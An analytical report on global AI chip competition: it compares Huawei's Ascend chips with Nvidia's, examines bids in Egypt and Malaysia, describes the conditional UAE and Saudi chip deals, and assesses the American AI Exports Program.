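| Published size | 2,008 Ascend chips | 20 megawatts at first |
| Rough equivalent in top Nvidia chips | A few hundred | 10,000 at first |
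| Position in early December 2026 | No known award | Agreements signed |

The estimate of 10,000 assumes each Nvidia chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Lee gives the centre's size as 200 megawatts, enough for 100,000 chips. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, those would cost $4 billion, four times the announced budget. The 200 megawatts is therefore more likely a long-term target than what the first $1 billion will buy.

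The State Department probably did not produce this deal in response to Huawei. Only 13 days passed between Bloomberg's report and the signing, and companies rarely put together a $1 billion project that quickly. Cassava had also said in March 2025 that it intended to bring Nvidia chips to Egypt. American diplomats may have sped up the announcement or helped with a licence, but the commercial plan existed before the tender dispute.

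Egypt has since moved further toward American suppliers. Its communications ministry was preparing an agreement with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups (Whitehead, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*, 2026). In November the American company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties announced a $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's new capital (XOL Africa, *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital*, 2026).

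Huawei could still win the Egyptian tender. Thompson (2026) noted on 8 September that Egypt had announced no decision, and it does not appear to have announced one since. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that neither Cairo nor Beijing wanted an exclusive relationship. Egypt could rent Nvidia chips to businesses and still buy a Huawei system for its security services. Porat's warning would then apply to part of the government's AI but not to most of the country's computing power.

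### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

The table compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, and its B300, from the more recent Blackwell generation. Speeds are in quadrillions of 8-bit calculations per second. The figures for the 950DT, 960 and 970 come from plans Huawei published in September 2025, so the finished chips may differ.

| Chip | Year of release | Speed | Memory | Memory transfer per second |
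|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2.0 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 1.5 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB |
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1.0 | 144 GB | 4 TB |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 2.0 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4.0 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB |

Stan ranks the 950DT above the 910C, but by this measure it is slower than the 910C, which joins two processors in one package. The 950DT makes up for some of the difference when running a finished model, because it has faster memory and can calculate with 4-bit numbers. Even the 970 would do fewer 8-bit calculations in 2028 than the B300 did in 2025. Nvidia also planned to start shipping a much faster generation, Rubin, in the second half of 2026.

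The table helps to put the Egyptian bid in proportion. If all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, they would match about 450 B300s:

2,008 × 1.0 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 446

The order comes to about 16 million TPP (total processing performance), the measure of computing power used in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. That rule would have let a single Egyptian buyer import more than this from Nvidia every year without a licence.

A small system can still be useful. Adapting a model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. Singapore's programme trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 billion more tokens, which works out as:

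6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10^22 calculations

If Huawei's 1,408 training chips run at half speed on 16-bit numbers and are busy 40% of the time, they could adapt a Chinese open-weight model to Egyptian Arabic in less than a day. Training a model from scratch with 10^26 calculations would take them about 11 years. Egypt could therefore have used Huawei's system to adapt existing models, but not to compete with OpenAI or DeepSeek.

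Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them, which uses more electricity. Its Atlas 900 SuperPoD links up to 384 Ascend 910C chips, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a 384-chip Huawei system used 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for a 72-chip Nvidia rack. The Huawei system did about 1.7 times as many calculations, so it needed roughly 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation.

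The 910C's higher power use would matter less to Malaysia than to a company building the world's largest data centre. If Malaysia spent half the project's budget on 910Cs at $25,000 each, including the servers, it would get about 9,900 chips, which would use about 14 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $13 million a year, compared with about $5.5 million for Nvidia chips doing the same work. The difference is about 1.5% of the project's budget each year, which a large discount on the chips could easily cover.

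Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has fewer users, and theCUBE Research warned that Egypt would have to support a type of system nobody had exported before. Telekom Malaysia would have to maintain both platforms if it kept its existing Nvidia service.

The difference is smaller for a ministry that only wants to run a popular open-weight model, because the developer may have already done the work. For example, DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run its models on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). But Chinese laboratories still train their best models mostly on Nvidia hardware, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

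### How many chips Huawei can spare

Huawei does not publish its chip output, and outside estimates vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which contradicts Kessler's estimate. Kessler had an interest in showing that American controls worked.

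Chinese customers want far more AI chips than Huawei can make. DeepSeek alone plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, about 80 times the number in the Egyptian bid. Huawei recently raised the price of that chip by 60%, citing a shortage of components.

Memory is a particular problem because American export controls have cut Huawei off from the latest AI memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In 2025, the research firm TechInsights found older SK Hynix and Samsung memory in 910C chips, which suggests that Huawei was using up old stock. Huawei designed its own memory for the 950 series but has given few details about production.

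Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity for the site, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work.

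Comparing two sites can't show how many chips Huawei will export, and nobody has published a reliable figure. The number depends on politics as much as on production. If Huawei made 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and exported 1% of them, those 6,000 chips would fill three orders the size of Egypt's. On the assumptions above, Malaysia's project would take 1.6% of the year's output. Twenty government projects of that size would take about a third, and Huawei would have to turn away many Chinese customers to supply them.

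China can therefore supply a few governments but not fill a vacuum across dozens of countries, at least for now. Huawei has raised prices at home, where it can sell everything it makes, while reportedly offering Malaysia steep discounts. It would probably make more profit this year by keeping the chips in China, so it seems willing to give up some money to win a first foreign government customer that it can cite in later sales. The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology.

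Huawei's ability to export chips may change quickly. Kessler's estimate and Bloomberg's figure were made within four months of each other in 2025, before Huawei began selling the 950 series. If output keeps growing and the 960 arrives on time in 2027, Huawei could offer foreign buyers more and better chips. But demand within China is also growing, so higher output does not guarantee more exports.

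### Latin America

Huawei is also considering using its newest Ascend chips in its own cloud services in Latin America, according to Mark Chen, who runs Huawei Cloud there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). He gave no timetable and said the 950 series was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China.

Under this plan Huawei would keep the chips and rent out their computing power. A government could try them without spending hundreds of millions of dollars or training engineers to maintain them, and Huawei could share a few thousand chips among many customers. The government could also leave more easily than if it had bought a data centre, but its data would be on servers that a Chinese company controls. A ministry that wants sovereign AI would object to this for much the same reason that Malaysia objected to American clouds.

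Brazil is the most interesting market for such a service because the November rule requires a licence to ship advanced American chips there. A Brazilian company waiting for a licence could rent from Google or Microsoft in the meantime, and Huawei would have to compete with them on price.

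## American chips and data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Huawei had no known success selling its chips in the Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia wanted far more computing power than Egypt or Malaysia and could pay for it. Washington agreed to sell them American chips on conditions, so there was no vacuum for China to fill. The concessions the Emirates made in exchange are some of the best available evidence of how seriously a government takes Chinese chips as an alternative.

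### G42 drops its Chinese partners

G42, Microsoft's partner in the abandoned Kenyan data centre, is based in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother. During the pandemic G42 set up a testing laboratory with the Chinese genetics company BGI and ran trials of Sinopharm's vaccine. It also used Huawei equipment and owned a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's parent. Total Telecom puts the stake at about $100 million.

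American officials feared that the Huawei equipment could give Chinese intelligence a way in. In February 2024 G42 said it would sell its Chinese holdings. It also agreed to remove the equipment. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* cites a Bloomberg report that G42 agreed to leave China after negotiating with the US government, which in return assured it of continued access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology.

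Microsoft (2024) announced in April that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Brad Smith joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, told Fortune (2024) that working with Microsoft "as an alternative to Huawei" was generally a positive development.

Contrary to what Porat's argument predicts, the risk of losing American chips pushed G42 away from China, because China had nothing comparable to sell it.

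### The agreements of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, two days after his administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump attended the launch of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus on 26 square kilometres, and American companies would help to run it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it would serve customers in the surrounding region, with nearly half the world's people living within 3,200 kilometres. The two governments reserved its computing for the large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The Emirates would therefore host a large amount of AI hardware controlled by others, which falls short of sovereign AI.

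The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion and involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the Emirates agreed in return to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

The partnership permits up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Using the 8-bit speed of the B300, each chip counts for about 36,000 TPP, the measure in the old rule:

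500,000 × 36,000 = 18 billion TPP a year

That is about 23 times the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year cap of 790 million, which did not cover purchases by trusted companies.

The same month, Saudi Arabia launched its own state-backed company, Humain, under the Public Investment Fund. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and xAI among its partners. By November 2025, Humain was discussing plans for about 600,000 Nvidia chips and a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI as its first customer, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*.

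### What has arrived

The approvals were much smaller than the announcements. The U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Middle East Institute (2026) dates the decision to 19 November 2025.

| | Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s for G42 | 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
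| Publicly known to be in place | Microsoft's chips, equal to 21,500 A100s (November 2025) | AMD systems, number undisclosed (August 2026) |
| Power announced | 5 gigawatts | More than 6 gigawatts |
| Power due next | 200 megawatts by the end of 2026 | Up to 84 megawatts, starting in late 2026 |

Neither G42 nor Humain appears to have published a count of Nvidia chips delivered. Xiao said in January that the first deliveries would bring the campus's initial 200 megawatts into service. Whether 35,000 GB300s would be enough for that depends on whether the department was counting modules or single processors, since each GB300 module holds two processors. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), Humain expects 84 megawatts to run about 27,000 processors, which works out to 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 35,000 modules would use about 218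 megawatts, and 35,000 single processors about 109 megawatts.

Microsoft has been more open. By November 2025 it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates. The A100 was Nvidia's leading chip before the H100. Microsoft also had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more, to be supplied as newer GB300s. That is roughly 8,400 processors, since a B300 does about seven times as many 8-bit calculations as an A100. They had not yet shipped, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*, but Smith expected them to within months. In August 2026, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* reported that Aleria, another Abu Dhabi company, was deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips.

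The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi are 4% of the planned campus's capacity. In mid-November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described them as due in 2026. Electricity supply may limit later phases. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reported that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

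TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported at the end of August that AMD's chips were running in Saudi Arabia for Humain's customers. Most of the country's other computing projects are at an early stage. In October, Humain was still seeking a builder for a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, estimated to cost $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

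Humain's borrowing gives a better idea of its progress than its targets do. In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that $293 million of this is for chips using about 25 megawatts, or around 8,000 processors at Humain's own ratio. The other $373 million is for substations and power lines that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt of computing, much more than these loans will buy.

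### Money in both directions

Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the Emirates between 2023 and 2029. By the end of 2025 it would have spent $7.3 billion, including its stake in G42 and $4.6 billion on data centres.

The Emirates has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, about 90 times as much. That ratio overstates the Emirates' commitment, because the pledge covers far more than AI and probably includes investments that its funds would have made anyway. But some of the money has gone into AI infrastructure. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, belongs to a group that bought the American developer Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of $40 billion. The group then committed another $5 billion, according to *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* (Rahman, 2026). *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data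 Center* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that G42's subsidiary Core42 has rented 20 megawatts of capacity in a converted office building in Minneapolis.

American AI companies also want Gulf funds to invest in them. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were discussing a share of a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI. Few of the governments Porat meets could offer similar investment.

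### The conditions and how Washington checks them

The 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 requires both companies to meet American standards for physical security, cybersecurity, export controls and checks on customers. G42 later built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules and systems for handling controlled chips. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* said that approved Emirati organisations would face regular audits and outside checks.

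G42 has proposed a system that would let American officials continuously see where each chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorised, because an audit shows only where the chips were on the day of the inspection. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) describes it as replacing periodic audits with cryptographic tracking. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the plan "unprecedented" at a congressional hearing in February.

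In March, American and Emirati officials said they were still exploring this system. The United States called its commitments "ironclad", according to UAE Preferred, but tied the supply of chips to "demonstrable security compliance", as Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported.

Continuous tracking should make it hard to move chips out of the country unnoticed. It is less certain to catch a Chinese company that rents the chips through a subsidiary whose paperwork looks legitimate. G42 also owns the clusters that produce the tracking data. Washington will still need outside auditors and good checks on customers.

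In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies to receive AI chips in the Emirates without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the American companies, which include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other buyers still need a licence or BIS's approval, and the permission for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations.

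The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. The American companies on the list have no such deadline, so Google, Porat's employer, has a more secure right to bring chips into Abu Dhabi than G42, which is based there. In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW reported that G42 declined to comment.

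The Emirates must match its AI investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. It reaffirmed that promise in July, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

Democrats at the February hearing asked about another payment. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, months before the chip approvals. Helberg rejected the implication that the purchase had secured the chips, saying that the United States wants to export AI technology anyway. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

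### The war with Iran

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video and claimed to show its location. The site is near an air base that American troops use.

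Emirati officials are changing the plan for the campus. They will probably spread most of it over several sites, and they are considering underground halls, air defences and, for the most sensitive military data, rooms inside mountains. The first phase is likely to stay where it is, with more protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Khazna, which is building the campus, told Bloomberg it had seen no slowdown in demand, Al-Eqtisadiah reported on 5 September.

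The war does not seem to have delayed the first 200 megawatts much, if at all. It could do more harm to later phases, which depend on foreign companies agreeing to put expensive servers within range of Iranian missiles. Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the projects could become high-tech buildings with no servers. Amazon and Microsoft had confirmed plans in Saudi Arabia by September, though Amazon's is for at most 50 megawatts by 2028.

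Buying American technology has exposed the Emirates to a danger that Porat's argument leaves out, because Iran chose targets partly for their American connections. A data centre with Huawei chips might have been safer. The alliance has also brought benefits. BIS cited Emirati support for the American campaign as one reason for easing the export rules in July, and TNW cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoun had approached the White House directly after the war began.

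### What Chinese companies still sell

G42's promise to leave China covered only G42, and the conditions on American chips bind only their recipients, so neither stops a Saudi bank from renting Chinese cloud services. Huawei opened a group of data centres in Riyadh in 2023 to sell cloud services, and Alibaba's cloud division opened its second data centre in Dubai in October 2025. Huawei has also long supplied phone networks in both countries.

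Chinese models also have customers in the region. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, said in early 2025 that it was running DeepSeek in its own data centre. Aramco also has a 49% stake in Humain, a large buyer of American chips.

These examples date from before the war, and current sales figures would better show how much business is left. But they suggest that American success with chips has not extended to every layer of the AI stack. The Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China, which is more than Saudi Arabia is known to have promised, but the agreement may be hard to apply to a free model that anyone can download.

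### Did the Gulf states prefer America or bargain with it?

Porat's supporters can cite the Emirates, which wanted AI and gave up many of their working relationships with Chinese companies when Washington and Microsoft made an offer. They kept to that choice through inspections, an expiry date and missile attacks. This is strong evidence of a preference, though perhaps for Nvidia rather than for America. If the best chips had come from South Korea, Abu Dhabi might well have gone there.

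The other explanation is that the Gulf states used their ties with China to get better terms from Washington. The US wanted G42 to cut its Chinese ties, which gave G42 something to bargain with. A government with no Huawei equipment would have had less to offer. Bloomberg describes a deal in which G42 left China in return for assured access to chips.

The order of events only partly fits this explanation. G42 gave up its Chinese partners in early 2024, but the largest allowance came in May 2025 and the licence-free access in July 2026, when G42 had much less left to threaten with. Investment in the United States and help in the war are more likely reasons for those later gains. Xiao also said publicly that G42 had to choose, which is hardly a threat. But the Emirates as a whole still had Chinese suppliers, so American officials may have had a possible return to China in mind without anyone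 mentioning it.

In December 2021 the Emirates suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets after Washington pressed it over Huawei's role in its phone networks, and the same month it ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. France had no equivalent of Nvidia, and the Emirates accepted conditions on AI chips that it might have refused for aircraft. Its leading AI company has even discussed coming under American ownership.

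If a Gulf leader had told an American executive in 2024 that "we will work with China", the statement would have been believable about phone networks or cloud services but probably a bluff about chips. The words Porat relayed are therefore weak evidence, because how much they mean depends on which technology is involved and what China can supply at the time.

G42's deadline in April 2027 will test Porat's warning better than anything said at Davos. If Washington refuses to renew G42's permission and the company goes back to Huawei, the warning will have come true in one of the countries where America had invested most. If G42 sells itself to American owners instead, Washington will have shown that it can set very demanding terms and still keep the customer, at least while Nvidia's chips are so far ahead.

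## The US government's programme to export American AI

The United States negotiated its Gulf deals one government at a time, with buyers rich enough to invest in American data centres in return. For the many countries that can't afford to do that, the Trump administration created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of American companies put together complete AI systems and US officials promote them abroad. The program is the closest thing to an official remedy for the absence Porat described. By early December 2026 it offered 33 packages, but no sales were publicly known.

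### From the order to the first packages

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", on 23 July 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to establish the programme, and the department announced the launch on the deadline, 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. One aim of the order, as quoted by CyberScoop, is to have "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide.

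Companies could not yet apply. The International Trade Administration (ITA), the part of Commerce that runs the programme, first asked them how it should work. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Export Promotion Is Aim of New DOC Program* gives 27 November as the deadline for comments. The ITA's *Press Releases* (2025) lists an extension, announced on 17 November at industry's request.

The International Trade Administration accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and received 78, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named 33 packages, or 42% of that number. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. Stan (2026) calls these the first group in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, so some of the other 45 may still be selected.

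In March, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* described the rollout as "delayed and sometimes marred by confusion". The official dates also point to delay. ITA intended to check each proposal within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so a complete proposal filed on the last day should have received an answer by about 19 September. Commerce published its list two months after that date, though it may have told some applicants sooner.

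The handling of single deals shows the confusion. In mid-March, the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) described a call for two kinds of group. "Pre-set" groups are standing teams with a complete offer, while "on-demand" groups form to pursue one deal and supply only the layers it needs. The call that opened two weeks later covered only pre-set groups. Commerce eventually set 30 November as the opening date for on-demand applications, eight months after companies had first expected to apply.

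In Semafor's paraphrase, Porat worried that the United States and its companies would not move fast enough. In this case the government was slow, taking almost 16 months to get from an order to a menu of AI exports. Huawei offered to build Egypt's AI data centres in 12 months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Washington, because Huawei has not built the centres and the US programme only has to be set up once.

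### What a package must contain

The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A group of companies, or consortium, must be able to supply all five layers of what ITA calls the full stack:

1. Hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. Systems for preparing and labelling data
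3. AI models
4. Security for the models and systems
5. Applications for a particular use, such as health care, farming or tax collection

A buyer does not have to take all five. ITA also reads the definitions broadly. Cloud services count as hardware, so a full-stack package does not have to include a new data centre. The business software company Salesforce leads a package that runs on its own cloud system on American infrastructure. Its subsidiary Informatica manages the data, and the AI agents use models from Salesforce or other companies. This could suit a ministry that wants a better way to answer letters, but a government that wants sovereign AI on its own chips would need a different package.

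An American company, called the "anchor member", leads each consortium. It must have no foreign parent and have experience of selling abroad. Other members can be foreign. The company that supplies the largest share of a layer by value must also join, so a consortium cannot win approval under a well-known name while leaving the main supplier out of the application.

ITA presumes that a package meets its test for American hardware if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. Packages that rely on AI chips made abroad may fall short. For example, if a package contains $100 million of hardware, $70 million of it is chips made in Taiwan, and none of that counts as American, the American share can be at most 30%. The result would depend largely on how ITA treats the American work that goes into those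 chips. ITA can still approve a package that misses the target.

The rules for models are tighter. An American owner must hold at least 51% of the company behind a closed model. A consortium can use a foreign open-weight model if a qualifying American company installs, adapts and supports it, but not one developed by a company from China or another "country of concern". That excludes DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. It is less clear how ITA would treat a model like Singapore's Qwen-based version of SEA-LION, though the version based on Gemma would not raise this question.

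These limits apply to what the consortium supplies. The call itself does not stop a ministry from buying American servers through the programme and later running Qwen on them, although a contract or an export licence might. Chinese companies cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners, but they can supply some hardware if the consortium discloses it.

ITA also allows an exception for what it calls National Champion Enterprises. In a package for its own country, a foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the AI model if the commerce secretary finds that this serves the American national interest. Telekom Malaysia, for instance, could in principle provide most of the infrastructure in a package for Malaysia, but not in one for Indonesia. The exception partly accommodates governments that want a domestic company in charge. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name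 dozen AI firms as 'national champions'* describes a separate plan to help American companies expand overseas and compete with Chinese rivals.

### Is Google on the menu?

Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, and several lead more than one, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). The article names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among them. Salesforce is also a lead company.

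Google is probably not among the other 14, because the Free Press Journal article on lead companies with Indian American chief executives does not mention Sundar Pichai, the best known of those executives. Google could still belong to a consortium that another company leads, and it would have to be a member of any consortium in which it supplied the largest share of a layer, such as cloud computing.

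If Google does not lead a package, it is most likely because it doesn't need to. It already sells most of the stack directly to governments and has more orders than it can fill. The programme can do more for companies that have a good product for one layer and need partners for the other layers.

### How Commerce chooses, and what the winners get

The commerce secretary consults the secretaries of state, war and energy and the White House science office before deciding whether to approve a package. Commerce uses no scoring formula and sets no limit on how many packages it approves. It approves any eligible package that it judges to be in the national interest, taking into account national security, cybersecurity and the aims of Trump's order. According to the US Department of Commerce's *FAQs*, it can refuse a package because, for example, people at a member company are under criminal investigation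 over export controls.

Applicants do not need a customer, but they must name at least one target country or region and describe the foreign competition there. ITA favours applications where demand already exists and American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. This is almost exactly the situation Porat described. Commerce can still approve a package for any foreign market.

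A chosen package receives one or more of four kinds of help, when officials think it is in the American interest:

- introductions to foreign officials, and lobbying on behalf of the consortium for particular contracts
- a place at US government events
- priority when BIS reviews its export licences
- priority referral to federal agencies that provide finance

The International Trade Administration does not guarantee that the Bureau of Industry and Security will grant an export licence, that a lender will approve a loan, or that the buyer will choose the exporter. The Commerce Department may even support a competing American bid.

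The gap between what the programme advertises and what it offers is widest in financing. The US Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, a page on the programme's website, advertises "priority access to federal financing". The April call creates no new fund and offers "priority routing" for referrals, which amounts to a better place in the queue. Consortia can ask for loans, guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk or money for feasibility studies, but each agency applies its own lending standards.

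A referral to a lender, most obviously the US International Development Finance Corporation, could help a sound project that needs a loan. It would do little for a project like the abandoned data centre in Kenya if customers there could not have paid enough.

### What a ministry would have to do

A health ministry that wants AI to help nurses write up their notes could start with the commercial staff at the American embassy, who would show it the packages available to its country. ITA works in about 80 markets, which leaves out many small countries. Other diplomats there can pass on a brochure, but they may not know much about buying servers.

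The ministry would then negotiate with the lead company. Its country's procurement law would still apply to companies selected for the menu, so the ministry may have to hold a public tender in which Huawei would be free to bid. The ministry would also need to decide who owns the hardware, where patient records stay, and which of the five layers it wants.

Faster licence review would help a Malaysian ministry that wanted its own chips, because of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which Commerce issued in the same week as the list of packages. Faster review would not help a ministry that rented from an American cloud company, or a buyer in the many countries where ordinary commercial sales require no licence.

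The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests making renting more acceptable by putting data centres inside the buyer's country and using "confidential computing", which uses protected parts of a chip to keep data hidden even from the company running the server. It also wants packages to give governments the means to test the models themselves. These measures would ease fears about privacy, but not the fear that Washington might one day cut off the service.

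The ministry could instead download an open-weight model or ask Huawei for an offer:

| | American package | Downloaded open-weight model | Huawei system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign permission | US licence for chips in some countries | None for the model | Some Ascend chips may breach US export rules |
| Finance | Referral to US agencies, with no guarantee | The model is free, but computing is not | Discounts reported in Malaysia; loan terms unknown |
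| Time | Depends on the tender, licence and lender | Days to weeks, then testing | 12 months to build, in the Egyptian bid |
| Who puts the parts together | The consortium | The ministry or a local company | Huawei and its partners |
| Main danger | Washington changes its conditions | Nobody is responsible when it fails | Washington retaliates, or Huawei cannot deliver enough chips |

If the ministry has a few good engineers, the download is probably the best place to start for the nurses' notes. The ministry can test the idea on a small rented system before committing to a supplier. A package makes more sense for a ministry without engineers, because one company would be responsible for the whole system. The American and Chinese offers compete most directly when a government wants thousands of chips of its own.

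Huawei's past success in phone networks owed much to Chinese state credit, so it is worth asking how much cheap credit would matter here. Take a system of 1,000 AI chips at $40,000 each, including servers, and a government that would normally borrow at 8%. A Chinese bank offers 4%. Those rates are invented for the example. The annual payment on a loan is:

payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the interest rate and n the number of years. Over five years, $40 million costs about $10.0 million a year at 8% and $9.0 million at 4%. At the government's normal borrowing rate, the saving is worth about $4.1 million today, the same as a 10% discount on the system. Over 15 years, the term of many port and railway loans, it would be worth 23%.

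Cheap credit therefore helps less in selling short-lived chips than it did with harbours. A 10% advantage could still decide a close tender, and a government that cannot borrow elsewhere at any interest rate would value the loan far more. An American agency willing to lend for five years could match most of what a Chinese bank offers. Under the present rules, the consortium would have to find out whether such a loan was available, while its competitor might already have one.

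### Pax Silica

The State Department works with partner countries on the supply of chips, minerals and other goods for AI through a separate effort, Pax Silica. In August 2026 it announced a project to get these goods across borders faster, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Working with Congress, the department is seeking to commit up to $50 million to a system that would certify where a shipment came from.

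The first trial will be with Panama's ports and customs service. About 3% of the world's sea trade passes through the Panama Canal. Jacob Helberg of the State Department told Bloomberg that Panama had shown interest. If the trial goes well, the department will extend the system to other partners.

Reliable records of where each chip shipment goes might let BIS approve honest buyers more quickly, but they would not give any ministry an AI system or stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

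### Would the deals have happened anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) criticized the programme in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security while applications were still open. They argued that the administration must use the programme as economic statecraft rather than to approve "deals industry would pursue anyway". For example, if Microsoft was already about to sell a system to a government and the embassy then arranged a signing ceremony, Commerce could count the sale as an export, but the programme would not have filled a vacuum.

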